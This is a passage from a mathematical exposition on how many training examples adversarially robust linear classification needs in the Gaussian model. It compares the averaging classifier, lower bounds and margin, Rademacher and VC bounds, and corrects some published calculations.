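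Each row has 100 times the dimension of the row above, but the last column grows by factors of 5 and 8, rather than the 10 that growth in proportion to √d would give. The growth is slower because the classifier needs enough examples to withstand the adversary, plus more to allow for ordinary noise. Withstanding the adversary takes about 0.0104·√d examples, which is 1, 10 and 104 for the three rows. The allowance for noise matters less as the dimension grows. In 10 billion dimensions the averaging classifier needs about 1,080 examples, 9 times as many as in the last row.

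### The lower bound for every algorithm

The robust figures so far concern a single method, so they don't rule out another algorithm that finds a robust classifier from one example. Theorem 11 of Schmidt and colleagues limits what any algorithm can do, even with unlimited computing time.

**A random mean.** The proof draws each coordinate of θ from a standard normal distribution, so the length of θ is close to √d. The algorithm can use this distribution, called the prior, and n training examples, but not θ itself.

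**What the examples reveal.** By Bayes' rule, the distribution of θ given the training set (the posterior) is again normal. Its mean is

μ = n/(n + σ²) · (average of the signed examples),

and each coordinate has variance σ²/(n + σ²). The labels and the individual examples add nothing to this average. A fresh signed example is θ plus new noise. From the algorithm's point of view, then, a fresh positive example comes from a normal distribution with mean μ, and a fresh negative example comes from one with mean −μ. Both distributions are round and have the same variance, slightly above σ².

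If no coordinate of μ exceeds ε in absolute value, the adversary can subtract μ from every positive example and add μ to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred at the origin, so the input contains no information about the label and any classifier errs with probability 1/2. For example, a classifier that outputs −1 on 30% of the shifted inputs errs on 30% of the positive examples and 70% of the negative ones.

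**How often the attack is possible.** Before the training set is drawn, each coordinate of μ is a normal variable with mean 0 and variance n/(n + σ²). The expected robust error of every algorithm is therefore at least

½ · P[ √(n/(n + σ²)) · ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε ],

where v is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers. This is the statement of Theorem 11.

To turn it into a number of examples, we need the size of the largest of d normal variables. With probability at least 1 − 1/d, none of them exceeds 2√(2 ln d) in absolute value. If n is at most ε²σ²/(8 ln d), the factor √(n/(n + σ²)) is at most ε/(2√(2 ln d)), and the attack is possible with probability at least 1 − 1/d. With σ = c·d^(1/4), this yields Theorem 6: every algorithm has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2 as long as

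n ≤ c₂ε²√d / ln d.

(This c₂ is a different constant from the one in Theorem 5.)

For the last row of the table, the coordinates of μ have a standard deviation of 0.02 after one training example. The largest of the 100 million coordinates is only about 0.12, well within the adversary's budget of 1/4. The example contains enough information for a standard error of 0.003%, but that information is spread thinly across the coordinates, and the adversary can erase all of it.

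The lower bound uses a weak adversary. It applies the same shift to all positive examples and the opposite shift to all negative ones. It computes this shift from the training data without using the classifier, so the same perturbation works against every classifier trained on those data. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the result also holds if the adversary moves the class means before the test examples are drawn.

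The different error levels in Schmidt and colleagues' Theorems 5 and 6 do not weaken the comparison between them, although a reviewer objected to the difference. Theorem 5 concerns a robust error of 1%, and Theorem 6 an error near 50%. If no algorithm can get clearly below 50% with a given number of examples, none can reach 1% either. Theorem 6 could not prove an error above 50%, because a classifier that ignores its input already achieves 50%.

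A more important difference is that Theorem 5 holds for every θ of length √d, while Theorem 6 averages over random θ. An average of nearly 1/2 implies that each algorithm does badly on typical θ drawn from the prior, but an algorithm could still do well on a few special ones. For θ = (√d, 0, …, 0), one example is enough to learn a robust classifier. In 10,000 dimensions with σ = 5, the first coordinate of the signed example is about 100, and the largest of the others is about 20. An algorithm that keeps only the largest coordinate gets a score of 100 ± 5 on fresh positive inputs, and an adversary with ε = 1/4 can subtract only 0.25 from it. The averaging classifier fails on this problem because it keeps the 9,999 useless weights. Such θ almost never occur under the prior. But Schmidt and colleagues note that an algorithm for real images could similarly need fewer examples if it were designed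 with the right prior information.

### The logarithmic gap

The two theorems place the robust sample complexity between constant multiples of ε²√d/ln d and ε²√d. These differ by a factor of ln d, which is about 9 in 10,000 dimensions and 18 in 100 million, and the theorems' constants widen the gap further. In the setting of the last row of the table, Theorem 6 rules out only n = 1. Evaluating the probability in Theorem 11 directly shows more, namely that the expected robust error is at least 48% with four examples and at least about 5% with five. From six examples onward this bound is practically zero, while the averaging classifier needs 117.

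Bhagoji and colleagues find the lowest possible error for each n in the same problem. Schmidt and colleagues count only the training sets for which the adversary can merge the two classes completely. Often the adversary can only bring the class means close together, and ordinary noise then causes many of the remaining errors. To account for this, Bhagoji and colleagues first solve the problem for a known mean. The adversary's best strategy is to move each coordinate of the mean towards zero by ε, or all the way to zero if the coordinate is smaller than ε in magnitude. The best robust classifier is linear, and its weight vector is the shifted mean. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) derives the same rule, known as soft-thresholding, for the best linear classifier.

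After n training examples, the learner faces this problem with the posterior mean μ in place of the known mean. Let r be μ after soft-thresholding. The smallest possible robust error is then about Φ(−‖r‖₂/σ). The earlier lower bound includes only the case r = 0.

Bhagoji and colleagues state that their analysis removes the gap, but they do not write out the resulting rate. A short calculation from their formula gives the rate when ε and c are fixed and n is much smaller than σ².

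1. A coordinate of μ has a standard deviation of about √n/σ, so it survives soft-thresholding only if it is more than t = εσ/√n standard deviations from zero.
2. Apart from factors that vary more slowly, a share e^(−t²/2) of the d coordinates survives.
3. For a small robust error, ‖r‖₂² must be several times σ², which is of order √d. This requires roughly √d surviving coordinates.
4. Setting d·e^(−t²/2) equal to √d gives t² = ln d, and hence n ≈ ε²σ²/ln d.

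The best algorithm therefore needs on the order of ε²√d/ln d examples. For a random Gaussian mean and fixed ε, the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues has the right rate, and the additional factor of ln d comes from using a plain average.

The difference is visible at the dimensions in the table, but it is smaller than ln d. For a random Gaussian θ with the same σ and ε, the averaging classifier again needs 3, 15 and 117 examples for 1% robust error, while the formula for the best algorithm gives 3, 8 and 37. Soft-thresholding helps because it sets to zero the many small weights, which contribute little signal and help the adversary more than the classifier.

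Later papers have not treated the logarithm as a major issue. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, keep the factor ln d when they restate the lower bound. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, call the result of Bhagoji and colleagues a slight improvement, and their own rates measure how fast the robust error approaches its minimum.

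Dan and colleagues also show that averaging can remain suboptimal however much data there is. With unlimited data, its weight vector points along θ, which is the best direction for standard error but in general not for robust error. One of their simulations has 50 dimensions, σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, with a mean of 0.6 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in each of the others. The adversary can cancel the mean in the other 49 coordinates, so the best robust classifier uses only the first and has a robust error of 31%. The averaging classifier's robust error levels off at 37%, according to the formula for robust error. Averaging avoids this problem when θ = (1, …, 1), because subtracting ε from every coordinate leaves the direction of the mean unchanged.

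### Other noise levels

The choice σ = c·d^(1/4) makes one example enough for standard accuracy. Carmon and colleagues generalize it by setting σ² = √(n₀d), so that about n₀ examples are needed. They prove that n₀ examples give the averaging classifier an expected standard error of at most 1/3, and that

n₀ · 4ε²√(d/n₀)

examples give it an expected robust error of at most 0.1%, provided that ε²√(d/n₀) exceeds a certain constant. Robustness thus multiplies the number of examples by a factor of order ε²√(d/n₀). This factor is large only if d is much larger than n₀/ε⁴. For ε = 1/4, that means a dimension far above 256 times the number of examples that standard learning needs.

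The alignment formula shows why the factor shrinks when the data are noisier. For a fixed target error, the averaging classifier needs on the order of σ⁴/d examples (but at least one) for standard accuracy and on the order of ε²σ² for robustness. Once σ exceeds d^(1/4), the standard requirement grows faster with the noise than the robust one. Below that level, the standard requirement stays at one example while the robust requirement falls as the noise decreases. The ratio of the robust requirement to the standard one is therefore largest, at about ε²√d, when σ is of order d^(1/4), which is the noise level Schmidt and colleagues chose.

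## What the margin bounds predict for the Gaussian model

A margin bound takes two numbers from the data, the data norm ρ and the margin γ. Both are easy to find in the Gaussian model. An input is x = yθ + σg. Its signal part has squared length d and its noise part has squared length close to σ²d. In high dimension the two parts are nearly perpendicular, so

ρ² ≈ d(1 + σ²).

With σ = c·d^(1/4), the noise makes up almost all of this, and ρ is about c·d^(3/4).

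The margin is largest for a weight vector of length 1 along θ, whose scores average √d with a standard deviation of σ. Half of all inputs therefore lie at least √d from the best boundary, and most of the others are only slightly closer, because σ is small compared with √d. For c = 0.5, the scores are 100 ± 5 in 10,000 dimensions and 10,000 ± 50 in 100 million. So γ is about √d, and

(ρ/γ)² ≈ 1 + σ² ≈ c²√d.

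For c = 0.5, the squared margin ratio is 26 in 10,000 dimensions, 251 in 1 million and 2,501 in 100 million. So the margin bound requires on the order of √d examples for standard learning, even though one example is enough in this model.

### A correction to the published calculation

Schmidt and colleagues make this argument in a paragraph on margin-based theory. They correctly give the data norm as Θ(d^(3/4)), but the preprint contains three slips in the steps that follow.

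To define the margin, they consider the probability that a Gaussian vector z reaches a certain length along the direction of θ. The printed condition is

P[⟨z,θ⟩/‖θ‖₂ ≥ ρ] ≥ 1 − δ, with z drawn from N(0, σ²I).

The distribution of z is missing its mean, θ. Without that mean, z points away from θ as often as towards it, so the median of the projection is 0. The condition also has the data norm ρ where it should have the margin γ, so read literally it requires a margin as large as the data norm. With mean θ, the projection has median √d, so with γ on the right-hand side the largest possible margin at δ = 1/2 is √d. This is evidently the intended statement, since the paper goes on to say that the model does not reach larger margins even at δ = 1/2.

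The third slip is the conclusion that the margin bound would indicate a standard sample complexity of Ω(d^(1/4)). The bound is √((ρ/γ)²/n), so it becomes small only when n exceeds (ρ/γ)², which is of order √d. The printed d^(1/4) is ρ/γ without the square. It is still technically correct, because Ω gives only a lower bound and √d is larger than d^(1/4), but the same premises give Ω(√d).

The exponent matters because they want to show that margin bounds hide the gap between standard and robust learning. Their lower bound for robust learning is of order √d/ln d for a fixed ε. If the margin bound required only d^(1/4) examples for standard learning, comparing the two would still prove that robust learning needs more data, by a factor of about d^(1/4)/ln d. With the correct exponent, the margin bound for standard learning is of the same order as the number of examples that averaging needs for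 robust learning, so the comparison shows no gap and their claim is stronger than the printed calculation suggests.

The conference version's main text keeps the claim that concrete models can need far fewer examples than the margin implies, but omits the calculation.

### Data that are unbounded and overlap

Gaussian data violate both assumptions of the textbook theorem, because their length is unbounded and the two classes overlap. One might therefore object that the theorem does not apply and that comparing against it is unfair.

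One can meet this objection by truncating the population to inputs whose squared length and score along θ each deviate from their averages by at most seven standard deviations in the unfavourable direction. A fresh example violates at least one of these conditions with a probability of a few in a trillion, so the chance that any of 200 million training examples does so is below one in a thousand. The training set is then practically always a sample from the truncated population, to which the theorem applies exactly. Truncation changes the standard error of any classifier by at most a few parts in a trillion.

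The correction makes ρ somewhat larger and γ smaller, but the squared margin ratio is still of order √d. In 10,000 dimensions, γ falls from 100 to 65 and the squared ratio rises from 26 to about 68. The squared ratio rises from 251 to 320 in a million dimensions, and from 2,501 to 2,690 in 100 million. The correction has a proportionally smaller effect in higher dimensions because the standard deviation of the score shrinks relative to its average.

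The soft-margin support vector machine offers another way out, since it tolerates violations. *Understanding Machine Learning* proves that its expected standard error is at most

(average hinge loss of the best weight vector of length at most B) + √(8ρ²B²/n),

if the user sets the weight of the ‖w‖₂² term to √(2ρ²/(B²n)). The data still need a bounded norm, because the hinge loss can change as fast as the length of x allows, so the truncation of long inputs stays. But a positive population margin is no longer necessary. In 10,000 dimensions, take B = 1/85, which corresponds to a margin three standard deviations below the average. The average hinge loss is then about 0.002%, and the bound reaches 1% at roughly 3.2 million examples. The hard-margin theorem reaches 1% at about 3.7 million examples on the truncated data.

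Overlap between the classes therefore does not cause the large numbers, and changing γ does not help. If γ is larger than √d, then for every direction more than half of the population has a score below γ, and a margin bound that counts violations is useless for a large sample. Lowering γ below √d only increases the squared margin ratio.

When one example is enough for the averaging classifier, a support vector machine does not need √d examples, because the two methods coincide for n = 1. The shortest weight vector that gives a single example a score of 1 is a multiple of yx, which is also the averaging classifier's weight vector.

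For a range of sample sizes, the soft-margin machine also produces the same classifier as averaging. With the textbook's recommended setting, B = 1/√d and n near σ², every training example has a score below 1. Each example then contributes equally to the weight vector, so the solution is a multiple of the averaging vector. At n = σ², the second term of the bound is about 2.8, while the classifier's standard error in 10,000 dimensions is about 10^(−45).

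### The margin on the training set

So far γ has been a property of the population. The margin on the training set can be much larger when n is small, so a bound based on that margin might be tighter.

For the max-margin classifier, this margin equals the distance from the origin to the closest weighted average of the training inputs, where each input is first multiplied by its label and the averages use nonnegative weights that sum to 1. This equality gives upper and lower bounds on the margin.

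1. The plain average of the signed examples is one of the weighted averages, so the margin is at most its length, as in the earlier example with noise of ±1. Here the squared length is about d(1 + σ²/n).
2. Now allow negative weights as well, as long as they sum to 1. This can only bring the closest point nearer to the origin. Any move away from the plain average is then a combination of differences between examples. The mean θ cancels in these differences, so they are pure noise and independent of the average. They span n − 1 random directions out of d, and a move along them can remove a share of only about (n − 1)/d of the average's squared length.

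The squared training margin therefore lies between about (1 − (n − 1)/d)·d(1 + σ²/n) and d(1 + σ²/n). When n is well below d, these are nearly equal, and

training margin ≈ √d·√(1 + σ²/n).

With a single example the training margin is the length of that example, which is about ρ. As n grows, it falls towards √d. Inserting it into the fast-rate expression (ρ/γ)²/n gives

(1 + σ²)/(n + σ²).

The expression is 1 for one example and about 1/2 when n = σ². It falls to 1% when n is about 99σ². The larger training margin keeps the expression from exceeding 1, but it does not make the bound informative with fewer examples.

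The next table gives values for d = 100 million, σ = 50 and ε = 1/4. The actual errors are those of the averaging classifier for θ = (1, …, 1), calculated from the formulas for the Gaussian model.

| Training examples n | Training margin | (ρ/γ)²/n | Actual standard error | Actual robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,100 | 1.00 | 0.003% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 51,000 | 0.96 | practically 0 | 75% |
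| 2,500 | 14,100 | 0.50 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 25,000 | 10,500 | 0.09 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 250,000 | 10,050 | 0.01 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The expression is still close to 1 long after the standard error has become negligible, and it falls below 1/2 only after the robust error has also become negligible. Actual theorems multiply it by constants, which makes the bounds even looser. The slow-rate bound for the training margin in *Understanding Machine Learning* is a confidence term plus four times the square root of the expression, so it stays vacuous until n is more than about 15σ², or 37,500 in this example. The 2026 bound by Hanneke and Kontorovich, which has a constant of 648, falls below 100% at about 1.6 million examples.

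### Wang and Thrampoulidis on the same data

In *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2020) made a similar comparison for standard learning. They wanted to know whether margin bounds explain why classifiers that fit their training data perfectly can still have low error on new data. They scale the noise to variance 1, so their mean vector η corresponds to θ/σ and has length √d/σ.

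They first show that the max-margin classifier has a simple form, with every training example a support vector, with high probability if d exceeds both 10n·ln n + n − 1 and a constant times n√(ln(2n))·‖η‖₂. In the Gaussian model with σ = c·d^(1/4), these conditions allow n to grow almost as fast as d^(3/4). When every training example is a support vector, all of them have the same score, and the restriction to nonnegative weights in the geometric argument has no effect. The squared training margin is then close to the lower of the two values that argument gives.

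This form lets them bound the standard error directly, without using a margin bound. Apart from constants and lower-order terms, they obtain e^(−E) with

E = ‖η‖₂⁴ / (d/n + ‖η‖₂²).

In the notation of the Gaussian model, E equals (d/σ²)·n/(n + σ²), which is the square of the argument of Φ in the formula for the averaging classifier's standard error. Their result thus has the right dependence on n, d and σ. They distinguish a high signal-to-noise regime, ‖η‖₂² > d/n, from a low one. The boundary is at n = σ², where the margin expression passes 1/2, but the actual standard error does not change abruptly there.

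Wang and Thrampoulidis then apply two margin bounds from *Understanding Machine Learning* to the same data. The main term of the population version is 2R‖w‖₂/√n, where R is the data norm after rescaling and w is any weight vector that gives every point a score of at least 1. They choose w = η and find that the bound grows without limit.

Part of this growth comes from that choice. The vector η gives a typical point a score of ‖η‖₂², much more than the required 1, so it is longer than necessary. The vector 2η/‖η‖₂² still gives practically every point a score above 1. With d = 10,000 and c = 0.5, ‖η‖₂² is 400, and the rescaled vector is 200 times shorter. The squared product of R and the length of w, which sets the number of examples, falls from 4.2 million to about 104. In general, rescaling brings the main term down to order

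1/√n + √(d/(n‖η‖₂²)).

They derive an expression of the same order for their other bound, which uses the length of the learned weight vector, and observe that it improves on the first. The improvement comes from the better scaling rather than from using the training margin.

In the Gaussian model, the second term of this expression is σ/√n, so the rescaled bound also requires more than σ² examples, as in the calculation above. Once n is far above σ², the bound does go to zero, but only as 1/√n, long after the actual error has become negligible. Rescaling therefore does not overturn Wang and Thrampoulidis's conclusion that margin bounds do not explain the low error of the max-margin classifier. They also cite earlier papers that reach similar conclusions for other linear models. Two of these papers insert sharp formulas for the margin into the bound and still do not reproduce how the error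 changes with the dimension.

### The margin that remains after an attack

The same tools can estimate the sample complexity of robust learning. For θ = (1, …, 1), the weight vector of length 1 along θ has an l1 norm of √d, so an l-infinity adversary with budget ε lowers its average score from √d to

√d − ε√d = (1 − ε)√d.

The data norm hardly changes. An allowed perturbation has length at most ε√d, while the inputs have length of about σ√d. The squared margin ratio therefore increases from about 1 + σ² to (1 + σ²)/(1 − ε)², and the predicted ratio of robust to standard sample complexity is

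1/(1 − ε)².

For ε = 1/4, the predicted ratio is 16/9, or about 1.8. It does not depend on the dimension d, whereas the actual ratio grows in proportion to ε²√d.

Other mean vectors give even smaller predictions. Every vector of length 1 has an l1 norm of at most √d, so for every θ of length √d the margin after the attack is at least (1 − ε)√d. If θ has only one nonzero coordinate, the adversary can subtract only ε from a score of √d, and the predicted ratio is close to 1. For a random Gaussian mean, the best weight vector is the soft-thresholded mean. The squared margin of that vector is about 0.66d at ε = 1/4, so the predicted ratio is about 1.5.

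The training margin is no better as a measure of adversarial robustness. Suppose d = 100 million, σ = 50 and there is a single training example. The learned classifier gives this example a score of about 500,100, and an adversary with ε = 1/4 can lower it by about 2,000, or 0.4%. By this measure, the classifier looks almost perfectly robust. On a fresh input, however, the same attack can lower the score by about ten times its original value.

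### Rademacher complexity with an adversary

The proof of the margin bound uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the weight vectors can match random signs. Bounding the robust error requires the complexity of the scores after the attack, y⟨w,x⟩ − ε‖w‖₁, so knowing that the margin shrinks by a quarter is not enough.

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, determined it up to a constant factor. For weight vectors of l2 norm at most W, they prove that

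adversarial complexity ≤ standard complexity + εW√d/√n.

They also prove that the adversarial complexity is at least as large as the standard complexity, and at least a constant times the added term. They call the added term's dependence on the dimension d unavoidable, in contrast to the standard complexity, whose formula does not contain d.

The upper bound holds because the adversary subtracts the same amount, ε‖w‖₁, from every score. Summing the scores with random signs multiplies this amount by the sum of the n signs, which is typically of size √n. Since ‖w‖₁ is at most W√d, dividing by n leaves a term of order at most εW√(d/n).

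In the Gaussian model, however, the standard complexity is about Wρ/√n, and ρ is of order d^(3/4). The contrast between a term with d and a term without it disappears once the actual data norm is inserted. With c = 0.5 and ε = 1/4:

| Dimension d | Data norm ρ | Added term ε√d | Increase in the complexity bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 510 | 25 | 4.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 15,800 | 250 | 1.6% |
| 100,000,000 | 500,100 | 2,500 | 0.5% |

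The adversary's share shrinks as the dimension grows. It cannot dominate at any noise level, because ρ is at least about √d, the length of the mean, and ε is below 1. Yin and colleagues regard their lower bound as theoretical evidence that robust generalization can be hard. In the Gaussian model, the adversarial complexity exceeds the standard one by a few percent at most, even though robust learning is much harder than standard learning.

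They also prove a lower bound for neural networks in which the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms is limited (a matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector). This bound has the same two terms, one proportional to ρ/√n and one to ε√(d/n), so the first again dominates on Gaussian data.

A sharper constant makes little difference. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) proves a similar bound for classifiers that use only the positive part of a linear score. For l2-bounded weights and an l-infinity adversary, its added term is εW√d/(2√n), half as large. The standard part of the bound can also leave out positive training examples with no coordinate larger than ε in absolute value, but high-dimensional Gaussian inputs practically never have all their coordinates that small.

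Yin and colleagues suggest limiting the l1 norm of the weights instead of the l2 norm, which removes the factor √d from the added term. For θ = (1, …, 1), this does not help with the main term, the standard complexity. With an l1 limit, that term depends on the largest coordinate of a random combination of the inputs, and the usual estimate for it multiplies the required number of examples by 2 ln(2d) compared with the l2 version. That factor is about 20 in 10,000 dimensions and 38 in 100 million. An l1 limit suits problems in which a few coordinates carry most of the signal, but here every coordinate carries the same amount.

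### A recent robust margin bound

More recent work has not changed this picture. Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos, in *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees*, bound the robust error for any class of classifiers whose output changes at a limited rate. Let ζ be the largest change in the score that the adversary can cause. With high probability, the robust error is at most

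average of max(0, 2 − score/ζ) over the training set + (2/ζ) · Rademacher complexity + a confidence term.

The complexity here is the ordinary, non-adversarial one. An example adds nothing to the first term if its score is at least 2ζ, because the attack can lower the score by at most ζ, which still leaves a margin of ζ.

For weight vectors of length 1 in the Gaussian model, ζ is at most ε√d, and the complexity term is about (2/ε)·√((1 + σ²)/n). The bound therefore requires a number of examples proportional to σ²/ε², which falls as the adversary becomes stronger, whereas the actual requirement rises in proportion to ε². Bertolace and colleagues note this effect and explain that a larger ζ also makes the first term a looser estimate of the error. A guarantee against a strong adversary also covers weaker ones, so one can avoid this dependence by replacing a small ε in the bound with a fixed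 value somewhat below 1/2. The bound then requires the same number of examples for all small ε, again of order σ².

In a remark headed "Price of robustness", they conclude that the robust sample complexity is of the same order as the standard one. But the remark compares only upper bounds, and in the Gaussian model both bounds are of order √d despite the gap between the true sample complexities.

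Their version for linear classifiers also needs a correction for l-infinity attacks. It bounds the Rademacher complexity by uv/√n, where u limits the norm of the inputs and v the dual norm of the weights. This is correct for the l2 norm, but for l-infinity inputs and l1 weights, the general bound has an additional factor of √(2 ln(2d)). Some such factor is necessary. Suppose that d = 2ⁿ and that the coordinates of the n inputs run through all possible sign patterns. For any random signs, some coordinate then matches them exactly, so the complexity is uv.

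### The VC dimension with an adversary

Bounds based on the VC dimension don't depend on norms or margins. For a fixed target error, O(d) examples are enough to learn a linear classifier in d dimensions. Schmidt and colleagues left open whether O(d) examples are still enough when an adversary perturbs the test inputs, and Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) showed in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* that they are.

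The "corrupted" version of a classifier outputs a third value, "always wrong", wherever the adversary can change the label, and otherwise agrees with the original. Learning the original classifiers with an adversary is the same as learning the corrupted ones without an adversary. The adversarial VC dimension is the largest number of labelled points on which the corrupted classifiers can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers. For linear classifiers with an offset in d dimensions, this dimension is d + 1 when the perturbation is bounded in any l_p norm with p ≥ 1, the same as without an adversary.

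It cannot be larger, for the following reason. If we scale each weight vector w to have dual norm 1, the classifier is robustly correct on a labelled point (xᵢ, yᵢ) exactly when uᵢ = yᵢ(⟨w,xᵢ⟩ − b) exceeds ε.

1. Take d + 2 labelled points. The list (u₁, …, u_{d+2}) depends linearly on the d + 1 numbers in w and b, so there are fixed numbers v₁, …, v_{d+2}, not all zero, with v₁u₁ + … + v_{d+2}u_{d+2} = 0 for every classifier. Choose their signs so that their sum is at least zero.
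2. Suppose that some classifier is robustly correct exactly on the points with vᵢ > 0. Then vᵢuᵢ is greater than vᵢε on those points and at least vᵢε on all others.
3. The sum of the vᵢuᵢ is therefore greater than ε times the sum of the vᵢ, which is at least zero. But it has to equal zero, so no such classifier exists.

The adversary only moves the threshold from 0 to ε, and the argument works for any nonnegative threshold. Cullina and colleagues obtain an upper bound on the sample complexity of order (d ln(d/η) + ln(1/p))/η², where η is the allowed excess over the best robust error in the class and p is the failure probability. The formula is the same with and without an adversary, so the predicted ratio of the two sample complexities is 1.

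On Gaussian data, the VC bound is also much larger than the margin bound. In 100 million dimensions, the VC dimension is 100 million and the squared margin ratio is 2,501. Yin and colleagues object that the VC result does not explain why robust generalization is hard in practice, and they prefer Rademacher complexity because it takes norms into account. In the Gaussian model, doing so reduces both the standard and the robust predictions by a factor of order √d but leaves their ratio close to 1/(1 − ε)².

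### Predicted and actual numbers

The table below compares the predictions with the numbers of examples the averaging classifier needs, for θ = (1, …, 1), c = 0.5 and ε = 1/4. The bounds apply the slow-rate textbook theorem with p = 0.05 to truncated data. For robust error, they use the margin after the attack and add the complexity term from Yin and colleagues. The squared margin ratios are typical values without truncation.

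| Dimension d | (ρ/γ)², standard | (ρ/γ)², robust | Bound for 1% standard error | Bound for 1% robust error | Actual, standard | Actual, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 26 | 46 | 3.7 million | 9.4 million | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 251 | 446 | 15 million | 28 million | 1 | 15 |
| 100,000,000 | 2,501 | 4,446 | 113 million | 206 million | 1 | 117 |

The slow rate accounts for much of the size of the bounds. At a target error of 1%, it multiplies the squared margin ratio by at least 40,000. The same factor applies to standard and robust learning, so it has little effect on how they compare. According to the two bounds, robust learning needs 2.6 times as many examples as standard learning in 10,000 dimensions, 1.9 times as many in a million and 1.8 times as many in 100 million. The predicted ratio falls as the dimension grows because the allowance for the tails shrinks relative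 to the margin. Over the same range of dimensions, the actual ratio rises from 3 to 117.

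## Why the margin overstates the samples needed

A margin bound uses only the lengths of the data points, and in the Gaussian model nearly all of that length is noise. The bound therefore has to allow for noise that lines up with the weight vector. If the weight vector has length 1, noise of length σ√d could shift the score by as much as σ√d. But the noise in a fresh example is independent of the weights, so it typically shifts the score by only about σ, a factor of √d less. In 100 million dimensions with σ = 50, the typical shift is 50, while the worst case is 500,000. The signal contributes at most 10,000, which is large compared with the typical shift but small compared with the worst case.

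The perceptron's mistake bound, (ρ/γ)², is also loose on Gaussian data. It holds for any sequence of examples with length ρ and margin γ, even if an opponent picks each one after seeing the current weights. In the Gaussian model, an opponent who could choose the direction of the noise could force about σ² mistakes. After M mistakes, the next one requires noise that shifts the score the wrong way by √(Md)/σ, which is 4√M standard deviations for c = 0.5. Random noise almost never shifts it that far. The first example always counts as a mistake because the weights start at zero, but after that the perceptron errs on about one example in 30,000. In 100 million dimensions, the bound allows 2,501 mistakes.

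### Memorized noise and alignment

The training margin is large for small n because the weights contain the training examples' own noise. When the averaging classifier is scaled to length 1, its score on a training example is the sum of a part from θ, equal to √d times the alignment, and a part from that example's noise, which is σ²/n times as large. With d = 100 million, σ = 50 and n = 100, a training score of about 51,000 consists of 1,960 from the signal and 49,000 from the noise. A fresh example's noise is not in the weights, so its score is 1,960 ± 50.

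The signal is only 4% of the training score, yet it is 39 standard deviations of the noise in a fresh score. Standard accuracy needs only an alignment of order d^(−1/4), but the fast-rate margin expression stays large until the alignment is substantial. The expression is (1 + σ²)/(n + σ²) and the squared alignment is n/(n + σ²), so apart from a term of at most 1/(n + σ²),

margin expression ≈ 1 − alignment².

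In 100 million dimensions, a weight vector whose alignment with θ is 0.012 has a standard classification error of 1%, but the margin expression is still almost 1. The expression falls to 1/2 only when the weight vector is within 45 degrees of θ, which takes about σ² examples.

Robustness at a constant ε also requires a constant alignment, because the l-infinity adversary lines its perturbation up with the weights. With n = 100 and ε = 1/4, the adversary can subtract about 1,995 from the score of a new example, slightly more than the 1,960 that the signal contributes. Reaching any fixed alignment takes a number of examples proportional to σ², and so to √d. A margin bound for standard learning therefore grows with the dimension at the same rate as the number of examples averaging needs for robust learning.

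### Where the resemblance ends

This explanation applies only to the Gaussian model with a constant ε, and it concerns growth rates rather than actual numbers. At ε = 1/4 in 100 million dimensions, the averaging classifier reaches 1% robust error with 117 examples, when the margin expression is still 0.96. When the expression has fallen to 1/2, the classifier can withstand perturbations up to ε = 0.84.

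For small ε, the growth rates also differ. Robust learning requires about ε²σ² examples, but the margin expression does not depend on ε. At ε = 0.01 in 100 million dimensions, the formula for the averaging classifier gives a robust error of 0.8% with a single example.

A Euclidean adversary with budget r lowers the score of a weight vector of length 1 by exactly r, so 1% robust error requires an alignment of (r + 2.33σ)/√d. The table gives the results for d = 100 million and σ = 50.

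| Euclidean budget r | Examples for 1% robust error | Margin expression at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 2,500 | 184 | 0.93 |
| 5,000 | 887 | 0.74 |
| 9,000 | 12,300 | 0.17 |

An adversary whose budget r is of the same order as σ can shift a test point by at most a few standard deviations, so a single training example can still be enough. The number of examples needed for robust learning grows like √d only when r is a fixed fraction of √d. At r = √d, which is 10,000 here, the adversary can move both class centres to the origin, and robust learning is impossible.

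No other method can do much better than the averaging classifier against this adversary when θ is a random Gaussian vector. By Schmidt and colleagues' argument, the adversary can merge the two classes whenever the posterior mean is shorter than r. That length is √d times the averaging classifier's alignment, so robust learning is possible only when the squared alignment exceeds r²/d, or equivalently when the margin expression falls below about 1 − r²/d. The ln d factor that separates the upper and lower bounds for l-infinity attacks is absent here.

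The resemblance also depends on θ. When θ has a single nonzero coordinate, one example can be enough for l-infinity robustness. But the data norm and the margin are the same as for θ = (1, …, 1), so a margin bound is the same for both problems.

When the noise is large enough, the margin bound no longer overstates how fast the number of examples needed for standard accuracy grows. If σ = √d/4, for example, 1% standard error requires an alignment of 0.58, which the averaging classifier reaches with about 0.51σ² examples. Ordinary noise along a single direction is then comparable to the signal, so even standard accuracy requires weights that point roughly along θ.

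### A data set with the noise reversed

Applying uniform convergence only to classifiers that a learning algorithm would actually choose may not avoid the problem. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) shows that, in a similar model, even the smallest useful class of classifiers is too large for uniform convergence to give a meaningful bound.

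The inputs have a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates, where D is much larger than n. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part is Gaussian with variance 32/D in each coordinate, so its squared length is about 32. Gradient descent starts with all weights at zero and takes one step of size 1 per example to increase that example's score, which adds yx to the weights. The final weights are the sum of the signed examples, which is n times the averaging weight vector, so they give the same classifier.

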